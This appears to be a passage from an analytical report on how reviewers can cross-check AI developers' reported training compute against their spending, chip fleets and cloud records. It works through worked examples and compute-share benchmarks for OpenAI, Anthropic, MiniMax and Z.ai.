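A reviewer who used the year-end figure would overstate the year's capacity by 64% to 94%, and most of the excess would end up in the residual. Fleets grow in jumps as whole data centres open, so neither growth assumption is likely to be exactly right. Rapid growth also makes old estimates unreliable. Some analysts expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have 5 to 6 GW each by the end of 2026, so the December 2025 figures are a poor guide to what either company could have trained this autumn.

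Prices also vary by contract. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion, about half of its $9.863 billion compute bill, on compute under short-term commitments. Rijo reports that this compute cost significantly more than similar compute under Anthropic's multi-year contracts. Suppose, for illustration, that an hour cost $2 under the long contracts and $3 under the short ones. Anthropic's total spending for the quarter would then have bought about 4.1 billion hours. A reviewer who assumed $2 throughout would calculate 4.9 billion, which is 20% too many.

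A developer's spending can include payments for computing it never used. Anthropic has promised Google a minimum amount of spending and must pay the shortfall if it uses less. *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) reports similar terms in Anthropic's agreement with Amazon.

If a developer owns its chips, a reviewer is better off counting them and finding out when they started work than estimating capacity from spending. Rent normally appears as an expense while the developer uses the chips, but a company that buys chips pays at the start and then spreads the cost over their expected life as depreciation. If it bought $10 billion of chips on 1 October and wrote them off over five years, that year's accounts would show a cash outlay of $10 billion but an expense of only $0.5 billion. Dividing either number by a rental price would not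 give the hours those chips could run.

Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, outside partners will provide and manage data centres while Anthropic leases the computing equipment, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). Anthropic expects the programme to make up a growing share of its compute. A dollar of compute expense in its 2028 accounts may therefore represent a different amount of chip time than a dollar in its 2025 accounts.

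### Commitments are not capacity

Press coverage of Anthropic's finances has focused on much larger figures for future spending. Reuters found commitments of at least $518 billion in the draft prospectus in September. The commitments were $542 billion to $567 billion in the October filing and about $895.4 billion in the November amendment. The November total includes short-term commitments, leases that have not yet begun and agreements signed after 30 September, and some of the payments run until 2045.

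None of this money had bought any computing by the time Anthropic reported it. The $895.4 billion is about 48 times the company's compute expense for the first nine months of 2026, so a reviewer who confused the two would calculate a large, false residual. Even the part due within twelve months of 30 September, which Sacra gives as $69.8 billion, is well above the third quarter's spending rate of about $39 billion a year. The commitments help a reviewer predict how fast the fleet will grow and identify the suppliers who should have records of it.

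Some commitments may never turn into spending. Anthropic can cancel most of its agreements with SpaceX with 90 days' notice, Almazora reports, but it can leave its Microsoft contract only if Microsoft commits a serious breach and fails to fix it.

### Capacity that the owner rents out

A reviewer also has to separate a company's total fleet from the part it uses itself, as the SpaceX agreements show. In May 2026, Epoch described a deal in which Anthropic would rent all of Colossus 1, about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. Further deals followed, and according to Forlini, by October they gave Anthropic access to up to $120.5 billion of compute through 2029. SpaceX has also rented capacity to Google.

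From the day Anthropic takes over Colossus 1, a reviewer has to subtract those chips from SpaceX's capacity and add them to Anthropic's. Over a full year, 300,000 H100-equivalents supply about 2.6 billion accelerator-hours, which at an MFU of 40% is enough for some 37 training runs of 10^26 FLOP. If the reviewer left the chips in SpaceX's total, SpaceX would appear to have that much unexplained compute. Leaving them out of Anthropic's total would allow Anthropic to do the same amount of unreported training without the comparison showing it. The December 2025 estimates need no correction because they predate the agreements.

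According to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*, SpaceX's deal with Anthropic brings in money from capacity that had been idle. If so, a reviewer who assumed that a developer with scarce chips keeps them all busy would have been wrong about SpaceX.

The price is another reason not to convert dollars to hours at a standard rate. If the whole $15 billion were for Colossus 1, Anthropic would be paying about $5.70 per H100-hour, nearly three times the highest price in the calculation for OpenAI. The true price is lower because the sum also covers part of Colossus 2, but Epoch suspects Anthropic is paying a large premium.

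One advantage of rentals for a reviewer is that both parties have records. SpaceX has sold shares to the public and had to describe its business in a filing, so a reviewer can compare Anthropic's account of the agreement with SpaceX's. Financial auditors often ask a company's customers and suppliers to confirm a balance for the same reason.

### What cloud providers' records could supply

To bill its customers, a cloud provider has to record the type, number and location of the chips each customer rented, and when each rental started and ended. With these records, a reviewer would no longer need to guess the average fleet or the hourly price, and could add up the hours by month and site. None of this requires the provider to look at the customer's data or models.

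Forlini reports that Anthropic warns investors that its suppliers Amazon, Google and Microsoft may "gain insight" into its business and compute requirements and use what they learn to compete with it. These companies also invest in Anthropic and are customers for its models. Their records come from outside the developer, which counts in their favor under the auditing standards, but the suppliers have their own interests in how the developer fares.

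The records would have to come from every provider, because when a customer uses several, each bill shows only part of the computing. For example, *This Is How Much Anthropic and Cursor Spend On Amazon Web Services*, from Ed Zitron's newsletter Where's Your Ed At, put Anthropic's 2024 bill from Amazon's cloud at $1.35 billion, while The Information had reported that Anthropic spent $1.5 billion that year on servers for training alone. Zitron concluded that Anthropic's full compute costs must be significantly higher than people had thought. The registration statement supports this conclusion. Compute expense in 2025 was three times the 2024 figure, which puts 2024 at about $2.4 billion, so the Amazon bill covered little more than half.

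Even complete cloud records have gaps. They show the hours a developer reserved, including idle ones, and omit chips the developer owns or leases directly, as Anthropic increasingly plans to do. A customer can also rent through a reseller or subsidiary, so the provider may not know whose work it is hosting. Billing entries also don't separate training from inference.

The developer's own scheduling software holds more detail. Anthropic has built a system that assigns jobs to chips across all of its cloud providers, so it presumably has some record of what each group of chips was doing. A reviewer could use such logs in place of several estimates. But the logs belong to the company whose figure is being checked, and the reviewer would need the suppliers' records to confirm that they cover all of its chips.

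## How is the comparison calculated?

A reviewer has to convert the reported FLOP, the compute bill and the chip fleet to one unit. Accelerator-hours suit this best because every kind of work occupies chips. FLOP would understate experiments, which waste more chip time than final runs do through waiting, debugging and failed jobs. If a developer spends 10% of its research and development hours on final runs at an MFU of 40%, and the other 90% on experiments at 20%, the final runs produce 18% of the FLOP. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a similar warning about their own figures, which are shares of spending.

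### From FLOP to hours and dollars

Chip makers give peak speed per second, so the earlier formula for accelerator-hours needs a factor of 3,600. Multiplying the hours by a price then gives the cost:

**accelerator-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × MFU × 3,600)**

**cost = accelerator-hours × hourly price**

The fleet needs only one formula:

**capacity = average number of accelerators × hours in the period**

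For example, Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, a 2024 language model, on 16,384 H100s. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) calculates from the model's parameters and training data that this took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. At an MFU of 40% and the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, the run would take 26.7 million H100-hours, or 68 days on that cluster, and cost $53 million at $2 an hour. Large training runs usually last two to four months, so 68 days is plausible.

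If a run mixes 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, the reviewer can't simply average the two peak speeds, because an H100 spends twice as long on each 16-bit operation. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, a paper from Nvidia, use a weighted figure:

effective peak = total FLOP ÷ sum of (FLOP in each format ÷ peak speed in that format)

For a run with half its FLOP in each format, the effective peak is 1,319 trillion FLOP per second. Using the simple average of 1,484 trillion would make the estimate of hours 11% too low.

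Erben and colleagues suggest that if a regulator cannot separate the number formats, it should use the peak throughput for the smallest one. This is cautious when converting chip-hours to FLOP, because it overestimates the compute. But when converting a declared run's FLOP to chip-hours, it underestimates the hours the run used, so too many hours are left unexplained.

The number format also affects the fleet's size in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) defines these by 8-bit speed, so the count applies to 16-bit training only for chips that, like the H100, run half as fast in 16-bit as in 8-bit.

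### Choosing a value for MFU

A reviewer can look up a chip's peak speed, but has to estimate MFU, and the result is very sensitive to it. These are the hours and costs for 10^25 FLOP on H100s using 16-bit numbers:

| MFU | H100-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.6 million | $11 million |
| 40% | 7.0 million | $14 million |
| 25% | 11.2 million | $22 million |
| 18% | 15.6 million | $31 million |
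| 10% | 28.1 million | $56 million |

Published values cover this whole range. Erben and colleagues give 20% to 60% as typical for training language models. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (2022) reports 42% to 56% in tests on up to 512 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. Efficiency looks lower in everyday work. Pedersen and colleagues found an average of 25% across 608 training jobs by one research group, and only about 14% for the largest jobs, which ran on 5,888 GPUs. An MFU of 40% therefore seems fair for a well-tuned run but optimistic for an average one.

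Reinforcement learning is less efficient still, because the model spends much of its time generating attempts. Denain and Wu assume 5% to 20% efficiency in their main text but give 1% to 10% in their appendix. The same run would take 20 times as many hours at 1% as at 20%, so a reviewer should convert reinforcement learning compute to hours separately from pre-training compute.

The estimate also depends on which hours the average MFU covers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an MFU of 21% for steady pre-training on Nvidia B300 chips, but 18% once the average includes the slow warm-up after each restart. Using 21% instead of 18% would make the estimate of hours 14% too low. The bill also includes time when the chips were waiting to restart, so the reviewer needs an average over every billed hour.

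Using the developer's own MFU makes the check circular. Engineers calculate MFU from the run's FLOP and hours, so putting it back into the formula returns the developer's own hours, even if the FLOP figure is wrong.

An honest mistake can inflate both the reported FLOP and the reported MFU. Pedersen and colleagues describe a job on 288 GPUs whose software overcounted the FLOP about threefold because it misread the model's design. The software reported an MFU of 54%, while counters on the chips indicated 26%. If a developer had reported both inflated figures, the errors would have cancelled and the hours would have looked right.

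A reviewer therefore needs an MFU from similar runs elsewhere or from hardware counters. These counters record how often a chip's matrix-multiplication units are busy, and the Nvidia method adjusts the result for the chip's clock speed. In controlled tests, after a correction for padding in the calculations, the method's estimate was nearly always within two percentage points of the true utilisation. On the 608 real jobs, it differed from the software's MFU by about six percentage points on average, partly because the software's count was wrong for some jobs.

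Baker and colleagues recommend erring on the high side when estimating MFU. The declared run then accounts for fewer hours, which makes it harder to hide another run. But a high estimate also causes more false alarms. If the reviewer assumes 40% and the developer achieved 20%, half the hours of an honestly reported run end up in the residual.

### Operations that chips repeat

In each training step, the model computes an output (the forward pass) and then works backwards to calculate how each parameter should change (the backward pass). The forward pass takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and the backward pass about 4. These add up to the 6 in the formula C ≈ 6 × P × D.

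The backward pass uses intermediate results from the forward pass. If these don't fit in memory, the chip can discard them and run the forward pass again, which adds 2 FLOP. It then executes 8 FLOP for every 6 that the developer reports, a third more. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts all 8, while MFU counts only 6.

Scher and Thiergart give the example of a developer that declares 10^25 FLOP when its chips executed 1.5 × 10^25. A gap that large is possible, but it is more than one full repeat of the forward pass would cause. Developers can instead repeat only the steps that use a lot of memory and little arithmetic. According to *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, this adds 2.7% to the FLOP for a model the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020.

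The reviewer can get the same number of hours by using either MFU with the reported FLOP or HFU with the executed FLOP. Mixing these pairs gives a wrong estimate. For example, Pedersen and colleagues describe a video model that trained at an MFU of 26%, or an HFU of 33%, which includes repeated operations. Dividing the model's reported FLOP by the 33% rate would make the estimate of hours 21% too low.

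The opposite mistake is to use MFU and then add a separate allowance for repeated operations. This counts those operations twice, because they already lower the MFU.

### OpenAI's compute in 2024

Epoch AI has worked through most of this calculation for OpenAI's 2024 spending. OpenAI has not published a FLOP count for GPT-4.5, its largest model of the period, so the example uses estimates in place of a reported figure. It therefore illustrates the arithmetic without testing whether OpenAI reports its compute accurately.

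The spending figures come from reports in The Information and The New York Times. OpenAI reportedly spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on inference, plus $1 billion on research compute "amortized over 'multiple years'", meaning that its accounts spread the full cost over those years. Epoch AI assumed two years, so it estimated the full research cost at $2 billion. It combined research and training into $5 billion of research and development compute because it did not know how OpenAI separates them. Adding inference brings the total to $6.8 billion, or about $7 billion.

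These figures are less reliable than final accounts because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, when the last quarter was still a projection. The total also depends on the two-year assumption, and using three years would raise it to $7.8 billion. But the general scale is believable, since OpenAI had large losses on revenue of about $3.7 billion, and inference costs of $1.8 billion would leave a margin of about 50%.

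For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI had better evidence about the cluster than about the FLOP, including satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Goodyear, Arizona. It therefore estimated the hours directly:

| | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|
| H100s | 40,000 | 100,000 |
| Days | 90 | 165 |
| H100-hours (chips × days × 24) | 86 million | 396 million |
| Price per H100-hour | $1.50 | $3.00 |
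| Cost | $130 million | $1.19 billion |

The low and high inputs are 10th and 90th percentiles. The three inputs are unlikely to all be low or all be high at once, so the cost probably lies well inside the range. The geometric mean of each pair gives about 63,000 chips running for 122 days, or 185 million chip-hours, at a cost of roughly $390 million.

For the other models, Epoch AI started from estimates of training compute in FLOP. It estimated 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4o. The geometric mean, 2.2 × 10^25, would take about 16 million H100-hours at an MFU of 40% and cost $31 million at $2 an hour. For Sora Turbo, a video model, the range was 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. For the o-series reasoning models, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took 1% to 30% as much compute as training the base models. All the final runs together cost about $0.5 billion.

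| Use of compute | Spending | H100-hours at $2 |
|---|---|---|
| Final runs of released models | $0.5 billion | 0.25 billion |
| Other research and development | $4.5 billion | 2.25 billion |
| Inference | $1.8 billion | 0.9 billion |
| **Total** | **$6.8 billion** | **3.4 billion** |

This table can't have a residual, because the $4.5 billion is whatever remains of the research and development budget after subtracting the final runs. If OpenAI had secretly trained a second model the size of GPT-4.5, its cost of about $0.4 billion would already be included in that figure. Turning the breakdown into an analytical review would require an independent estimate of how much OpenAI should have spent on other research.

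### Two routes to the total

The total can be checked against evidence about OpenAI's spending and chip fleet. At $2 an hour, which Epoch AI describes as the general industry price, $7 billion buys 3.5 billion H100-hours.

The fleet-based estimate is much lower. OpenAI's power disclosures imply that its fleet grew from 103,000 to 386,000 H100-equivalents during 2024, a leap year with 8,784 hours.

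| Growth during 2024 | Average fleet | Capacity | Price implied by $7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of chips each month | 244,500 | 2.15 billion hours | $3.26 |
| Same percentage each month | 214,000 | 1.88 billion hours | $3.72 |

The spending route therefore gives 63% to 86% more hours than the fleet route. The difference is 1.4 to 1.6 billion hours, seven to nine times the middle estimate for GPT-4.5. A reviewer who relied on the $2 price would attribute these extra hours to OpenAI, although its fleet probably could not have supplied them.

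Assuming the fleet grew earlier in the year can't close the gap. Even if all 386,000 H100-equivalents had been running since 1 January, they would have supplied only 3.39 billion hours.

A higher rental price could explain most of the gap between the hours OpenAI's spending would buy and the hours its fleet could supply. According to Epoch AI, one-year rentals of H100s cost about $3 an hour in 2023 and fell to the low $2s during 2024. If OpenAI was still paying 2023 prices, $7 billion bought about 2.3 billion hours, only 9% to 24% more than the fleet could supply. Older chips may also have raised the average price. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so renting one for $1 an hour costs $3.17 per H100-equivalent hour. But OpenAI reportedly rents mostly on long contracts, which tend to be cheaper.

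Epoch AI notes that Anthropic's reported compute spending may include auxiliary costs as well as chip time, and the same could be true of OpenAI's.

The fleet may also have been larger, because OpenAI rounded its power figures. If the true values were almost 0.25 and 0.65 GW, with the same number of chips per gigawatt and steady monthly additions, capacity would rise to 2.4 billion hours and the implied price would fall to $2.91. If the $1 billion for research was also the full cost rather than one year's share, total spending would be $5.8 billion and the implied price $2.42. Together, these two fairly small corrections would bring the price close to the market rate.

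Microsoft's own use of OpenAI's models probably doesn't explain the gap. Epoch AI thinks the spending figure excludes that use, and the power figure probably does too.

Epoch AI made a similar comparison for a single date, the end of 2024. It estimated OpenAI's rate of spending at that time and converted it at contemporary prices into a fleet of 506,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 297,000 to 773,000). Its estimate from power was 384,000 (interval 276,000 to 485,000). The intervals overlap, and the difference between the estimates is much smaller than the one for the whole year. This could mean that prices were high early in 2024, or that the estimate for the end of 2023 was too low. For the end of 2025, the two methods nearly agree, at 1.64 million and 1.74 million.

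Epoch AI prefers the power-based estimate because OpenAI disclosed the power figures itself, and because estimating the size of its chip fleet on a single date from a year's spending requires more assumptions. The power-based estimate seems the better choice for 2024.

### Matching the periods

Developers use most of a model's training compute months before they release it, so Epoch AI compared OpenAI's spending in 2024 with models released or announced from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025.

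This one-quarter shift has a large effect. GPT-4.5 came out in February 2025, but OpenAI probably trained it between May and September 2024. A reviewer who compared 2024 spending with 2024 releases would leave it out, and the estimated cost of final runs would fall from about $0.5 billion to perhaps $0.1 billion. The other $0.4 billion would look like unexplained computing. The 2025 comparison would then include a large model with no matching use of chips.

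Allowing a quarter between the end of training and release is only a rule of thumb. It was too short for GPT-4.5, which was released about five months after training probably ended. Reviewers who know when a run took place should ignore the release date and assign the run's hours to the months when it was running. They should also split a run that spans two periods. If GPT-4.5 trained from the start of May to the end of September, 40% of its hours belong to the second quarter and 60% to the third.

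GPT-4.5 also shows roughly how much it helps to compare over a shorter period. Training it took between 4% and 21% of OpenAI's capacity for the whole of 2024. If the fleet grew by a steady percentage, it averaged about 236,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter. A cluster of 40,000 to 100,000 H100s training throughout that quarter would have used 17% to 42% of OpenAI's capacity for the quarter.

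### Ratios to track each quarter

A reviewer who repeats the calculation every quarter can also watch for sudden changes. Five ratios seem most useful, and four of them have at least a rough value for OpenAI in 2024.

| Ratio | OpenAI in 2024 | What a sudden change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Final training hours ÷ capacity | About 9% to 10% for GPT-4.5 alone, using the middle estimate | A large run started or ended, or the developer left one out |
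| Final training spending ÷ all research and development spending | About 10% | More experiments, or a run in the wrong category |
| Compute spending ÷ capacity in hours | $3.26 to $3.72 | New prices or chips, or an error in the fleet or the bill |
| Inference spending ÷ revenue | About 49% | New prices or more free users, or training costs recorded as inference |
| Reported FLOP ÷ FLOP possible at peak speed in the declared hours | Unknown | A change in efficiency or number format, or a counting error |

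The last ratio is the implied MFU, which came to 86% for the sample entries in the EU's documentation form. A value that high for 16-bit training would suggest that the developer overstated the FLOP or left out some hours.

The compute used for final training varies over time. At OpenAI it may have taken a quarter of capacity from July to September 2024 and very little from January to March, so a jump in either of the first two ratios is weak evidence of a problem. Spending per hour should change more gradually, because most contracts last for years. For OpenAI it appears to have fallen from about $3.50 in 2024 to between $1.72 and $2.03 in 2025. Cheaper rentals and newer chips account for some of that, but the drop is more than 40% in a year, so a reviewer should recheck the 2024 fleet and spending figures before looking for a hidden training run.

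## What shares of compute normally go to final training runs, other research and inference?

To use the calculation as a test, a reviewer needs an estimate of how much compute normally goes to research and inference that doesn't come from the developer under review. Other developers are the obvious source. In OpenAI's breakdown for 2024, final training runs took about 10% of research and development spending, but data from one company in one year can't show whether OpenAI was typical.

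Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, have since provided figures for comparison. MiniMax makes language and video models, and Z.ai makes the GLM family of language models. Both disclosed their spending on research and development compute in the documents for their January 2026 share listings in Hong Kong. They also publish most of their models, so outsiders can estimate how much compute the final training runs took.

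### Final runs at MiniMax and Z.ai

Denain and Wu took total spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs. For each model released in the period, they took a FLOP count, mostly from Epoch AI's database, and converted it to dollars using an assumed MFU and an assumed price per chip-hour. They counted both pre-training and post-training. If a company had released both a base model and a fine-tuned version, they counted the base run only once. As in the OpenAI estimate, they matched each spending period with the models released one quarter later.

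| Developer | Spending period | Research and development compute | Final runs | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–December 2024 | $5 billion | about $480 million | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | about $32 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | about $27 million | 12.3% |

The dollar amounts for final runs are calculated from the other two columns. All three companies spent most of the money on things other than the final runs of released models, although OpenAI's budget was more than 20 times either of the others.

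Nobody outside the companies knows the true MFU or the price they paid, so Denain and Wu ran a simulation. They assumed that MFU in pre-training was probably between 15% and 35%, and that an hour on a chip probably cost between $1.50 and $3.00 (the 10th and 90th percentiles of their distributions). The MFU range is lower than usual because they assumed that the companies trained on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections between chips. They then drew an MFU and a price at random 50,000 times and calculated the share each time. The percentages in the table are the medians.

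Within each draw, Denain and Wu used the same MFU and price for every model, reasoning that both depend mostly on the market and the period. This widens the range of results, because an MFU that is too high for one model is then too high for all of them, and the errors can't cancel.

The assumptions about MFU and price account for nearly all of the reported uncertainty. If the two vary independently over these ranges, the middle 90% of results runs from about half the median to twice the median, even when every FLOP count is correct. A reviewer with the companies' chip-hours instead of their bills would not need the price, so the range would be narrower.

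### How firm the percentages are

MiniMax's 22.6% figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02. MiniMax did not publish enough about the model for a proper estimate, so Denain and Wu assigned it a 90% interval of $5 million to $51 million, with a median of $18 million. They put Hailuo 02 at about 40% of the compute in MiniMax's final runs for 2025. They support this by noting that Hailuo products brought in 32.7% of the company's revenue that year, and that companies tend to spend more on training the models that earn more.

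Without the Hailuo family, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That is close to the figures for Z.ai and OpenAI, but it is a lower bound because Denain and Wu removed Hailuo's final runs from the numerator and left all the video research in the $141 million denominator. If video took a third of the research budget, roughly in line with its share of revenue, the figure for the remaining models would be about 18%.

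The totals used to calculate these shares are also less certain than figures from a listing document should be. Epoch AI's separate breakdown of the same documents puts MiniMax's research and development compute at $142 million for January to September 2025, which is $1 million more than Denain and Wu give for those nine months and the previous quarter combined. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the second half of 2024. The two analyses may define the category differently, or one may contain an error. If MiniMax spent another $20 million in the last quarter of 2024, its share would be about 20% instead of 22.6%.

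Z.ai's total also covers only the fees it paid to outside computing suppliers. The company owns and leases some equipment too, but it does not disclose in its listing document how much of that cost went to research. Including the research portion would lower the 12.3%, though probably not by much, since Z.ai appears to rely mainly on outside suppliers.

All of these percentages are shares of spending. The final runs' share of FLOP is higher, because experiments run at a lower MFU. If the experiments' MFU were half that of final runs, the final runs' share of FLOP would be about 37% for MiniMax and 22% for Z.ai. A reviewer who works in accelerator-hours can use the spending shares directly if an hour costs about the same for final runs and experiments.

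The "other research" category can also include very large training runs. According to Epoch AI, Meta trained Llama 4 Behemoth on 32,000 H100s and never released it. In a breakdown like this one, the whole run would count as other research. A reviewer therefore can't assume that a research share of 80% or 90% went to small experiments. A benchmark built from these companies also includes any large runs they didn't release.

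### Research against inference

The split between research (including final training runs) and inference is easier to estimate, because companies and journalists report spending on the two separately.

| Developer | Period | Research and development compute | Inference compute | Inference share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5.0 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% |
| OpenAI | 2025 | about $8 billion | about $8 billion | about 50% |
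| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% |
| MiniMax | January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% |
| Z.ai | January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% |

The figures for the two American companies come from press reports, and Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates somewhat speculative. The Chinese figures come from the listing documents.

OpenAI is the only developer here with figures for two years, and its split changed substantially. From 2024 to 2025, its research spending rose by about 60%, while its inference spending more than quadrupled. A reviewer who applied the 2024 split to 2025 would have expected OpenAI to spend about $4.3 billion on inference, roughly half of the actual amount. The other $4 billion would have looked like extra research or hidden spending.

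OpenAI and Anthropic also account differently for customers who reach their models through a cloud company. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic pays for the computing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft use to serve its models, which came to roughly 10% of its total compute in 2025. OpenAI did not pay for the computing that Microsoft used to serve OpenAI's models, which may have equalled up to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet.

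The inference share is about 50% for OpenAI and 33% for Anthropic if these customers are excluded for both companies, and up to 60% and 40% if they are included. Either way, the gap between the companies is 17 to 20 percentage points, about twice the gap in the table.

The evidence for Google DeepMind is much weaker. Epoch AI infers from Alphabet's accounts that DeepMind used about 1 million H100-equivalents for research at the end of 2025, which would be a little over 60% of DeepMind's estimated total. SemiAnalysis, an industry research firm, estimated that DeepMind's training took about 40% of all Google's computing capacity. That would be nearly 90% of Epoch AI's estimate for DeepMind, leaving very little to run Gemini for users. Epoch AI finds the SemiAnalysis figure hard to reconcile with Google's statement that about half of its machine-learning compute went to the cloud business.

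### What 2026 looks like so far

OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 bill, but that figure does not separate research from inference. The half-year results from MiniMax and Z.ai are more useful, though they list research expense and cost of sales rather than compute. Research expense includes salaries, and cost of sales includes costs of serving customers besides compute.

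MiniMax's research expense rose 138.8% year on year to $296.9 million in the first half of 2026, while its cost of sales rose 258.1% to $95.8 million, according to *MiniMax上半年收入同比暴增283%，开放平台成第一大收入来源，经调整净亏损扩大111.2%* (卜, 2026). Cost of sales therefore grew from 18% to 24% of their combined total.

On the same measure, Z.ai changed faster, going from 6% to 25% in a year. *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%，开放平台及API收入暴增2736%* (李, 2026) reports that its cost of sales rose from 95 million to 702 million yuan, mainly because of fees for computing services. Research expense rose by a third, to 2.13 billion yuan.

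These lines are a fair proxy for the compute split, at least for 2025. For the first half of that year, they gave an inference share of 18% for MiniMax and 6% for Z.ai, compared with 21% and 5% for compute alone (over nine months in MiniMax's case). If the proxy still holds, Z.ai's inference share has risen about fivefold since the period its listing document covered, and a reviewer who used the old figure would greatly underestimate it.

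Anthropic's registration statement reports all compute costs on one line. In 2025, serving customers cost about 60 cents per dollar of revenue. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure bill was 48 cents per dollar of revenue, down from $2.51 in early 2025, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter post on the filing. Inference is only part of that bill, so the 2025 ratio of 60 cents no longer applies.

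How much of the 48 cents went to inference depends on the margin. If the 85% margin discussed in press coverage of the filing applied to that quarter, and computing was the only cost of serving customers, inference took 15 cents, or 31% of the compute bill. At a 60% margin, it would have taken 40 cents, or 83%. Until Anthropic publishes the split, a reviewer can't tell whether its research share has risen or fallen since 2025.

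### Evidence from inside clusters

Cluster logs record what the chips were doing, unlike company accounts, which record what developers paid for computing. The published logs are older, and most come from research organisations with few or no paying customers.

Hu, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter*, published six months of job records from 2023 for two clusters at the Shanghai AI Laboratory with 4,704 A100s in total. In one cluster, pre-training used 94% of the GPU time but made up 3.2% of the jobs, while tests of model quality used 0.8% of the GPU time and made up 92.9% of the jobs. In the other cluster, pre-training used about 70% of the GPU time.

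These shares measure something different from the 10% to 23% of research spending that goes to final runs. The 94% covers all pre-training jobs, whether or not the model is released, so it includes trial runs and abandoned runs. The laboratory also did other work elsewhere, and a single cluster may be set aside for large jobs. Applying a company-wide share to one site can therefore mislead a reviewer, because a developer could truthfully report that a data centre reserved for pre-training spent nearly all its hours on it.

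Meta's research clusters had a similar pattern. *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters* (Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues, 2024) covers 4 million jobs run over 11 months, which used about 150 million A100-hours. More than 90% of the jobs needed less than one server, and together these used less than 10% of the GPU time. If commercial developers are similar, most of their "other research" compute goes to fairly large jobs, and a reviewer with access to the logs could account for most of the hours by examining a small fraction of the entries.

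*Sustainable AI* (2022), a study from Meta by Wu, Raghavendra and colleagues, reports that the company's AI power capacity was split roughly 10% for experiments, 20% for training and 70% for inference. Meta then used AI mainly to recommend posts and advertisements to billions of people. The figures are too dated to apply to language models, but they show that inference can take most of the capacity once a product is mature.

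The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory that publishes its models in full, measured the environmental impact of creating a series of models with up to 13 billion active parameters (Morrison, Na et al., 2025, *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*). Development work had about half the impact of the final training runs. If impact is roughly proportional to compute, the final runs used about two-thirds of the total, several times the share at the three companies.

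Part of this gap probably comes from what each analysis counts. The institute's researchers added up the work behind a particular series of models, while a company's research budget also pays for unsuccessful projects, products in other fields and models due in later years. The institute also trains much smaller models and can build on published methods. Its figure is a reasonable benchmark for a small open project, but a reviewer who assumed a two-thirds share at OpenAI would have expected the company to spend more than $3 billion on final runs in 2024.

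### Why the shares move

Timing alone can change the share that goes to final training runs severalfold. Without GPT-4.5, OpenAI's final runs in the 2024 comparison would have taken about 2% of research and development spending instead of 10%. If a company trains one very large model every 18 months, its share will be high in some calendar years and low in others, even if its research doesn't change.

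Distance from the frontier should matter too. The leading developers have to run many experiments that fail to find out what works. A follower can read their papers, study their models or train on their outputs, so it should need fewer experiments for each final run. MiniMax's 22.6% is consistent with this, and Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from its Claude models for use in training. But Z.ai was also behind the frontier, and its share was close to OpenAI's. MiniMax's share also barely differs from the others once Hailuo is excluded. Denain and Wu consider the evidence inconclusive.

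Reinforcement learning has changed both the size of final runs and the amount of research behind them. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is the clearest example. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Every previous GPT model had used more than its predecessor.

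Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. New reinforcement learning methods then made extra post-training far more valuable. Epoch AI estimates that these methods let a developer cut pre-training compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that once needed $200 million of pre-training and $2 million of post-training could be matched with $20 million of pre-training and the same $2 million of post-training.

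OpenAI could in principle have applied the new post-training methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks competitive pressure left OpenAI too little time to do this, and that OpenAI also lacked the post-training data and the compute for the necessary experiments, which require more compute on a larger model. So OpenAI scaled up post-training on a smaller model as far as it could.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's total research and development compute kept growing. Epoch AI expected it to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025, and later put the 2025 figure at about $8 billion. If OpenAI's final runs had still cost $0.5 billion in 2025, their share would have fallen from 10% to 6%, and with a smaller flagship model it may have fallen further. GPT-5's size has an ordinary explanation, and nothing in Epoch AI's account suggests that OpenAI was hiding a run, but a reviewer who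 expected training compute to grow in line with the research budget would have found the model suspiciously small.

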